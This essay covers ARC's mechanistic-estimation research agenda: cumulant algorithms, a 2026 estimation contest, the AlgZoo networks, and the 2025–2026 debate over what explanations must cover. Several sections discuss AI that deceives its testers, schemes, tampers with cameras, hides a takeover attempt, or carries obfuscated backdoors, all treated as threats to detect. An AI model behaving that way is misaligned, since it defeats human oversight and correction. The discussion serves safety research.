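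1. The inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, so all their cumulants are known.
2. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants in an exactly predictable way. If the weights are W, the means μ become Wμ and the covariances C become WCWᵀ.
3. The activation function bends the distribution. The algorithm approximates the new cumulants with the first few terms of a series.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer and reads off the means at the end.

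The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K and drops the rest. For a bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the dropped cumulants measure how far the activations are from a bell curve. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many weakly related numbers, so the total is close to a bell curve and the dropped cumulants are small.

The third step needs care. Suppose two ReLU units receive totals with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. The series for the covariance of their outputs begins

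0.5² × 0.1 + ½ × 0.399² × 0.1² ≈ 0.0250 + 0.0008 = 0.0258

which is correct to four decimal places. But for the variance of a single unit's output, 1 takes the place of 0.1, and the same two terms give 0.330 instead of the true 0.341. Making the network wider doesn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate terms in which the same unit appears more than once in a different way. When they left out this adjustment and a related one, the overall error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

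They prove that for networks of width *n* and any fixed depth, the best version of the algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order *n*/ε². Sampling takes *n*²/ε², so the algorithm is faster by a factor of *n*, apart from constants. The proof requires polynomial activation functions and ε² no larger than about 1/*n*². ReLU isn't a polynomial, so Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm experimentally on ReLU networks 256 units wide.

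| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling, for the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher, once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Depth is the weak point because each layer adds to the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/*n*)ᴷ for a network with L hidden layers of width *n*, so a deeper network has to be wider to keep the same bound. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or at very high accuracy on a narrow network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to make them fast on hardware.

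The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes, it had a typical error under 30 per cent even for events with a chance of around 1 in 570,000, for which that many samples would almost always give an estimate of zero. This result doesn't reverse the one from 2024, when ARC's method for rare outputs lost to importance sampling, because the 2024 test used trained language models, while these networks are random and their inputs follow a simple formula.

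Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### A contest that sampling could win

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. Contestants received the weights of random MLPs and had to estimate each final unit's mean output within a fixed number of operations. AIcrowd multiplied each entry's squared error by a factor that rewarded using fewer operations. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in its announcement that it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and avoid sampling entirely.

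Networks in the first main phase were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, traces the alternatives' problems to errors that build up over all 32 layers. Each layer introduces a small error into the estimated means, which later layers neither shrink nor enlarge. The gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Two teams did well by replacing random inputs with the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. Another quickly calculated from the weights which units were almost always on or off, then used its samples on the rest. The leaders published nothing, so the survey could not cover their methods.

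For the second phase, the organizers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive, and the change worked. In September, a one-person team described its 504aldo entry in *Everything we tried*. The entry used third-order cumulants and scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. A full table of these cumulants would have more than a billion values, and ARC's own algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo stored the table as a sum of contributions from each layer and used only a quarter of the budget. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code.

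One of 504aldo's improvements depends on a small set of numbers fitted to eight example networks. This is doubtful under Winer's rule, because it relies on other random networks resembling those eight. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, which cover a separate prize for ideas, say ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

Changing the networks after sampling had won looks a little like Beta's retreat to convex solids in Lakatos's dialogue. But ARC had said from the start that the sizes would probably change, and it lists deep networks as an open problem instead of excluding them. The first phase doesn't refute the principle, since a better mechanistic algorithm for deep networks may exist. It is some evidence against the principle, though, because ARC had publicly expected mechanistic methods to be best and sampling did better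 on the harder networks. The second phase is weaker evidence for the principle than the score suggests, because the organizers chose the shape of the networks to suit cumulant methods.

### Networks that have learned something

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is an estimator for random networks, and the inductive step is a way to update that estimator after each step of training. Training can make a few high-order cumulants very important, in which case an algorithm that drops them will give the wrong answer.

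ARC's first serious attempt at trained networks used MLPs with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. The advice here is a collection of tables describing a polynomial that approximates the network. An infinite sum over ways of combining these tables gives the cumulants of the output. ARC thought a program could learn the tables while the network trained. In 2025 it could compute enough of the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for layers that were merely large. It had no finished algorithm whose error it could compare with sampling's, and it saw some reasons to expect the algorithm to be slower in practice.

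In January 2026, ARC released a set of much smaller test cases, described in *AlgZoo*. They are networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC calls a network explained when there is a good mechanistic estimate of how well it performs.

For a sequence of two numbers, someone can build a perfect network by hand. It keeps two values, *a* and *b*, which start at 0. When it reads a number *x*, it replaces them with

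*a*′ = ReLU(−*a* + *b* + *x*)

*b*′ = ReLU(*a* − *b* − *x*)

After the second number, the network outputs the first position if *a* is larger and the second if *b* is larger. Given 3 and then 1, (*a*, *b*) goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (0, 2), so the network correctly outputs the second position.

The trained version has 10 parameters and works in nearly the same way. Two quantities that should balance differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network sometimes gives the wrong answer when its two inputs are almost equal. ARC used this imbalance to work out an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 with a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

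| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

In the 432-parameter network, ARC found one unit that approximately stores the largest number so far and several that store the largest when one number is left out. It used this idea to build a 99 per cent accurate network by hand. But it couldn't explain most of the trained network's 16 units and had no way to account for the errors in its approximations. An estimate of this network's accuracy would have to be within about 0.2 percentage points on average to match 10,000 samples. ARC set this as an open challenge and said it would consider a solution a major breakthrough.

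So ARC's methods work better on a random network with 16.8 million parameters, the size used in the contest's second phase, than on a trained network with 432 parameters. This suggests that the methods succeed on random networks because those networks have very little structure to explain, whereas ARC needs methods that work on networks with structure. Winer's warning about a red flag concerned problems of this kind, in which an estimator has to be given information about structure.

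Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026, put it even more strongly in the discussion of his post *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). He wrote that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. This seems to conflict with ARC's claim to have more or less understood the two smaller networks in the table, probably because people analysed those networks by hand, whereas Christiano wants a general algorithm that also works on much larger models. One reader replied that their tool had calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code was private.

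### Watching a network during training

Even a good algorithm for analysing finished networks might fail in the worst case, because of the kind of obfuscation used in ARC's 2024 theorem on backdoors. Writing for ARC, Winer says that analysing a network's weights would be hopeless if someone could scramble them this way.

ARC hopes to avoid the problem by running an explaining program alongside training. The program could follow every step and record each piece of structure as it forms, before later steps make it unrecognizable. For example, it might be impossible to recover a secret key from a finished network, but the program would have had access to the key when training added it.

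Watching training can also reveal facts that nobody could find in the weights. Suppose a training procedure generates 1,000 random networks and keeps the one with the highest mean output. That mean will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above what an estimator for random networks would predict. The weights may contain no pattern that explains this, because the network came out highest by chance. A program that observed the selection can supply a correction that raises the estimate, but the estimator has to use it without being able to check it. ARC thinks that is acceptable, because the principle already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs.

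But the guarantee depends on the hardest part of the plan, which is showing that whenever training can find a piece of structure, another program can find the explanation with a similar amount of compute. ARC isn't sure what form the explanation should take. Winer's best guess is some kind of compression. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce AlphaZero, the game-playing AI, but running that short description would mean repeating all of AlphaZero's training. A useful explanation might therefore include a series of longer descriptions that take less time to run. ARC already knows that its first version of this idea doesn't quite work, for example when a network begins by scrambling its own weights.

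Real inputs are also difficult because no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. Winer would let ARC learn about these inputs from samples but still require it to analyse the model mechanistically. He argues that the outside world, unlike the model, has not been optimized by training to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them. ARC had spent very little time on this part of the plan.

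### What Christiano staked in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan. He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, make the methods work with real-world data, and answer questions about a model's behaviour that can't be answered by sampling.

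Christiano described the plan as two bets. The first, a form of the no-coincidence principle, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and he thinks this is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have explained most of the surprising patterns they found by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what gradient descent finds. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

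Christiano also calls ARC's bet specific and falsifiable, and says that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will realize this within 6 to 12 months, a period that runs into 2027. Someone who had returned to ARC commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique of the programme, that ARC now had clearer and bolder answers to most of the objections than in 2025.

Christiano has said that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. This is a stronger commitment than ARC's 2021 forecasts, and researchers can measure whether a method meets that standard. They can also see whether anyone at ARC manages to explain a network with 432 parameters. Christiano still hasn't named a particular result that would make ARC stop.

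## The dispute over what an explanation must explain

The plan Christiano described in 2026 replaced an earlier version, which David Matolcsi had criticised in 2025. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after joining, he volunteered to write up its plans for the public, but he could never present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu. He finished only after leaving, when he no longer believed in the plan. People at ARC usually gave its most ambitious version a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, while Matolcsi gave it about zero. On its website, ARC recommends his three posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

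One of these objections led to a long exchange in which ARC changed its position. The exchange is a good example of how ARC responds when someone finds a flaw in its plan.

### Barack Obama and the well-behaved model

In the version Matolcsi knew, ARC would train an explanation alongside the model. A loss function would measure the explanation's quality, and an algorithm would keep improving it until it covered everything about the model that had an explanation.

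But some things a model does have no explanation inside the model. If someone types "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The two words go together because a man of that name won an election in 2008, and historians could trace the causes back further, but none of that history is in GPT-2. The network learned only that the words occurred together in its training data. Matolcsi calls facts like this empirical regularities, and he thinks an explanation should take them as given.

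It is hard to decide which facts an explanation may take as given. Testers might notice that a model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to. If the explanation can take this as given too, it will miss a model that behaves nicely only because it has worked out that people are testing it. ARC seemed to have to choose between demanding a reason for everything, which would make its algorithm search GPT-2's weights for the causes of the 2008 election, and leaving some facts unexplained, possibly including the most dangerous fact about a model.

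### Where to spend the effort

ARC planned for its loss function to reflect how much each part of the model's behaviour mattered, rather than draw a sharp line around what had to be explained. The algorithm would explain the easiest and most important parts first and stop when it had used up its budget, a fixed share of the computation spent on training. Matolcsi calls the problem of dividing up this budget "capacity allocation", and he thought nobody knew how to solve it.

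Suppose a model knows and uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that just lists them. But if the loss function rewards such connections, the algorithm may use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This could take far more computation than training did, and the algorithm might never get to the deception.

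Matolcsi wasn't sure that an obvious remedy, explaining only as much as the model itself knows, made sense. ARC was then studying tiny networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it is odd to ask what such a network knows. ARC also couldn't just explain the model's thinking and ignore its picture of the world, because the two are probably hard to separate and a model's thinking, like a person's, may be full of quirks that it can't explain.

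ARC also considered working backwards from the harm it wanted to prevent. If a slow but trustworthy AI could identify whether any action is catastrophic, ARC could combine it with the model and explain why the combined system so rarely reports a catastrophe. That explanation might show which parts of the model matter. Most of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there assumed that such an AI was available, but ARC had no concrete way to trace the AI's outputs back to the relevant parts of the model.

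### Explanations that cite a goal

Matolcsi expects to find food on the shelves when he goes to a shop in the morning, because the staff are fairly competent and filling the shelves is their job. He doesn't know where they buy the food or how it gets there. In a world full of people pursuing goals, short explanations often have to rely on those goals in this way, and ARC calls such explanations teleological.

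Explanations that appeal to an AI's goal and competence are dangerous in the SmartVault. "The AI's goal is to make the cameras show a diamond, and it is very good at its job" explains the reassuring picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras. The same problem comes up if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. ARC needed to allow some explanations of this kind but not too many, and Matolcsi never found out which ones it would allow.

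Tools cause a similar difficulty. If an AI solves problems by running Python code, a full account of its success has to include why the Python interpreter works. ARC again answered that the explanation need only contain as much as the model knows. Matolcsi objected that this would explain why the AI expects to succeed, whereas ARC wanted to explain why it does succeed.

### Usual and unusual reasons

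In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi returns to the worry that ARC's anomaly detector would flag an ingenious new defence along with real tampering. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, even when a robber used a new kind of drill. His colleagues thought only something stranger than that would cause one. They couldn't settle the question because nobody had an algorithm to test.

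A looser definition of a "usual" reason might miss the betrayal that ARC most wanted to catch. A scheming AI could choose all its actions to gain the most power in the long run. It would then cooperate during training and later turn on its owners for the same reason.

ARC therefore also worked on an easier problem, safe distillation, where it is clear what counts as an anomaly. A trusted model T answers slowly, an untrusted model U learns to give the same answers quickly, and the task is to detect when U departs from T without running T. In Matolcsi's chess counterexample, T is minimax, which searches every possible continuation of the game, and U is a strong chess network. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search, so even a perfect definition of an anomaly gives little help in finding one here.

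For the robot swarm, ARC's proposal relied on the fact that half-finished tampering looks strange. If someone deletes half of an honest guard's actions, the robber may get the diamond, but all the cameras will agree that it is gone. If someone deletes half of a tamperer's actions, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this was clever, but he saw several problems:

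- A plan with 40 actions has 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, or about a trillion, so checking them all would take too long.
- An AI that hires someone to do the tampering may leave no half-finished version to find.
- If the robber is also attacking the cameras, deleting half of an honest guard's actions leaves some cameras unprotected, and the guard looks like a tamperer.

ARC acknowledged the last problem and had no solution.

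Matolcsi also accused ARC of patching, saying the idea felt "tacked on" after ARC realised that its original plan failed in unfamiliar situations. But he wasn't sure of the history, and he noted that the appendix to Christiano's 2022 post on anomaly detection seemed to contain a forerunner. Christiano did suggest comparing the causes of two sensor readings there, so the charge is at least partly wrong about the timing. Matolcsi also complained that, more than two years after that post, he knew of no concrete proposal for using heuristic explanations to make this comparison, and that complaint is harder to answer.

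His post on rare outputs, *Low Probability Estimation*, includes a test he thinks is hopeless. The task is to estimate the chance that ChatGPT, when prompted with ten randomly chosen English words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could drift towards that ending in countless ways, and if ChatGPT can search the web, the chance also depends on what is on the web.

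ARC might not need accurate probabilities if it used the estimates only in training. An attacker would look for kinds of input on which the estimated risk was high, and training would then lower the estimate. But the attacker would have to describe a realistic class of inputs on which the model might misbehave, even when it couldn't find a single example. The estimate would also have to be very reliable, or training might lower it without making the model safer.

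### The replies of 2025

One defender of the plan answered that gradient descent already solves a problem like capacity allocation. A language model doesn't have room to memorise every fact. It has to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it does better to compress "apples fall" and "pears fall" into something more general. Researchers choose only the loss function, and training makes these trade-offs. The defender hoped that a suitable loss function for explanations would lead to the same trade-offs, so that an explanation would take a fact as given only if the model had memorised it. Deception would then need an explanation, because the model works out how to deceive rather than memorising it.

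Matolcsi wasn't convinced. Gradient descent favours simple models that predict well, so he wasn't surprised that it finds a good model of the world. But this preference doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming. ARC's algorithm would have to explain the scheming even when doing so didn't simplify anything or matter to the model's performance, while ignoring all the other facts that don't matter to performance. Matolcsi's argument is stronger, because the analogy shows only that a loss function can produce sensible trade-offs nobody specified, not that it would produce the ones ARC needs.

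Jacob Hilton defended the more modest goal of developing a theory of heuristic explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought such a theory would probably be useful for something, even if ARC had to revise its plans for using it. He also said the objection about empirical regularities was among those that worried him most. Matolcsi replied that these regularities would be a problem even for the modest goal.

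After discussing the problem with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it, if only because any model that poses a serious challenge will have learned from real data. He still thought the problem would be easier to deal with once ARC had a definite notion of explanation, but he now saw some value in working on both at once.

Another reader wondered whether ARC could make the question purely mathematical. One network would generate the inputs from random numbers, and another would judge whether the model's response was catastrophic. The rate of catastrophes would then depend only on the three networks, not on the outside world. Matolcsi answered that this would only move the difficulty into the network that generates the inputs, which must have learned from real data and so has the same brute facts about Barack Obama in its weights.

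### Explain the computation, learn the data

Christiano gave a new answer after he returned to ARC in 2026. He said ARC had expected in 2025 to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, and he agreed that this was alarming. If the value of a queen needs no explanation, it is hard to say why a model's honesty should need one.

ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, including how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chances against a given opponent. An explanation may take as given only facts about data from an unknown source, such as what people type into a chatbot.

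Under this rule, "Obama" can follow "Barack" without further explanation, but a model's good behaviour can't be a brute fact, because it results from a computation. Christiano considers one way good behaviour might still qualify as a brute fact. Suppose someone draws prompts at random but throws away any on which the model M would misbehave. M's good behaviour on the remaining prompts is then a fact about the data. But stating this fact requires describing M, so the fact is about as complicated as M itself. A method that prefers simple facts would reject it, but could still accept the link between "Barack" and "Obama", which takes up only a tiny part of a model.

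| | ARC's plan in 2025 | ARC's plan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What may an explanation take as given? | Simple regularities, including some logical facts | Only facts about the data |
| What does it have to cover? | The behaviour that matters most | Everything the model has learned |
| What happens to unimportant details? | They compete for the explanation's budget | The estimator works out more of them when it has more time |

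The last two rows depend on a change in the mathematics. ARC's estimators used to take only a quantity *X* and an explanation π. They now also have a computation budget, *m*, and ARC writes them as

G_*m*(*X* | π)

As in the matching sampling principle, a random network needs no explanation. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, a single π of roughly the same size should be enough for typical questions. Picking out a very specific question may require extra advice, about as many bits as it takes to specify the question, which is negligible for a question that takes 1,000 bits.

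Suppose a chess program chooses between equally good moves by computing a scrambled code from the position. The explanation should record that the program does this, but the individual choices follow no pattern worth recording. An estimator with a small *m* can treat them as coin tosses, and one with a larger *m* can calculate more of them. The explanation therefore no longer has to prioritize important facts over trivial ones. It has to include all the structure the model has learned, and the estimator can handle the rest.

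The data still need separate treatment. Writing for ARC, Winer gives a simple case in which the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown mean. With invented numbers, suppose the variance is 1 and the model fails on any input above 4. A hundred samples are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.1, and everything else comes from analysing the model. If the samples average 0, the failure rate should be about 1 in 32,000, and an error of 0.1 either way in the mean would put it between about 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 48,000. The hundred samples would almost certainly contain no failures.

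This works because someone already knows that the inputs follow a bell curve. For real inputs, Christiano would use machine learning to represent the relevant facts about the world, such as that a calculator gives accurate results. He acknowledges that the problem of capacity allocation then returns, because ARC has to decide which facts about the data to model. He proposes learning everything needed to predict the model's loss, which he thinks would include at least everything the model could have learned from training. The explanation would then account for why the AI really succeeds, including why its tools work.

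### A bolder claim with a later test

Christiano said the new answers were more falsifiable than the old ones, whether or not Matolcsi found them comforting. He denied that the change was a "shell game", but conceded that it made the whole plan look more ambitious and moved the difficulty to the plan's earlier steps.

ARC gave up an excuse for failing to explain things. In 2025, if it couldn't explain something about a chess network, it could have called it an empirical regularity. Now, as Christiano points out, it would have to count this as a failure. ARC could easily have written a patch in Lakatos's bad sense instead, by keeping its brute facts and adding a rule that good behaviour never counts as one.

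So the new position is easier to test. It would count against the position if a network were trained on an exactly defined task and nobody could predict its behaviour from its weights as efficiently as by sampling, even with an explanation as long as the network. The small AlgZoo networks are candidates. Repeated failure to predict their behaviour this efficiently wouldn't prove that no explanation exists, but ARC could no longer attribute the failure to the data.

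Pure mathematics may already contain an awkward case. The Hadamard conjecture concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. It says that such a grid exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Suppose someone fills in a 20 × 20 grid at random. Two rows agree in exactly ten places with probability 0.176, and there are 190 pairs of rows. Treating the pairs as independent, the expected number of suitable grids is

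2⁴⁰⁰ × 0.176¹⁹⁰ ≈ 10⁻²³

Yet mathematicians have constructed grids of this size. They have also found clever constructions for many other sizes, and they overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true. But Matolcsi reports that ARC looked for a simple reason why it should hold for every multiple of 4 and couldn't find one. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. This is uncomfortable for ARC but hardly refutes its view, because someone may still find the explanation.

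*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early ARC post about the plan, also makes moving the difficulty to the earlier steps look less like an evasion. It divides the work into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular event happened because of a given explanation. It already names finding them as the step where the plan is most likely to fail, so Christiano has moved the difficulty to where ARC had long expected it. ARC also expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months, but in 2026 Winer said that nobody had even turned the idea behind the third into a well-defined conjecture.

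The revision leaves the hardest parts of Matolcsi's objection for later. Unfamiliar robberies, web searches and real prompts all involve the outside world, and separating facts about the world from facts about the model isn't ARC's main focus. Christiano thinks ARC could test its approach to this quite quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do. The order is sensible, since the later problem won't matter if ARC fails at the earlier one. Until then, though, nobody can check whether the distinction between data and computation works in practice.

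Christiano also accepts a large exception for an AI that builds a second AI. The second AI is part of the first one's environment, so an explanation of the first may have to take the second one's good behaviour as given, much as Matolcsi does with the shop's staff. Christiano agrees that the first AI might be as uncertain about the second as people are. He says ARC offers methods that both human and automated researchers could use, not a promise that all future systems will be aligned.

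A further, practical objection is that companies may keep adapting a model they trained years earlier, when ARC wasn't building an explanation alongside it. Matolcsi thought ARC might have to ask them to restart training from scratch, and the 2026 version has the same problem.

Matolcsi hasn't said whether the new answer satisfies him. He thanked Christiano for the update but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond usefully.

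### What people want

A reader of *Returning to ARC* raised an objection that would stand even if ARC could explain every computation. The reader argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant and the situation they are in, so no fact inside the model determines which of its computations count as serving people well. Carrying out an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, someone has to know what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken, who else was affected and whether the employee could have asked. Examining the employee's brain wouldn't answer these questions. Explanations of a model's computations could still help with narrower questions, such as whether a system had opened files it shouldn't have.

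The objection is weaker against ELK as ARC first posed it, because an honest reporter only has to say where the diamond is, and the owner can decide what to do about it. But ARC now hopes to train models against an estimate of how often they cause catastrophes, so somebody has to define a catastrophe. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to. He favours an AI that keeps its user safe, acts on the user's current preferences and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The AI would have to make the world better, as the user would eventually judge it, without manipulating that judgement. He expects it will be years before ARC can test ways of doing this.

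Christiano came closest to answering the objection in a reply to someone else. He wrote that ARC is working first on computations, where questions have exact meanings, and will then move on to observable events, which are still fairly easy to define. After that, it has to deal with things nobody can define precisely. For instance, he would like to say that the presence of a diamond is whatever causes certain patterns in what people observe. He has some ideas about why this should work, but called them "far from a complete story".

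Christiano thinks questions about observable events could help a lot. ARC's estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over, but people could ask it how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated. The estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins. If the AI could hide its actions from the investigators, people could instead ask what they would find if they shut down every AI before investigating thoroughly. He thinks good answers to this question would achieve most of what ARC wants, though they still wouldn't be foolproof. An estimator that predicts what investigators would find has the same weakness as the human simulator.
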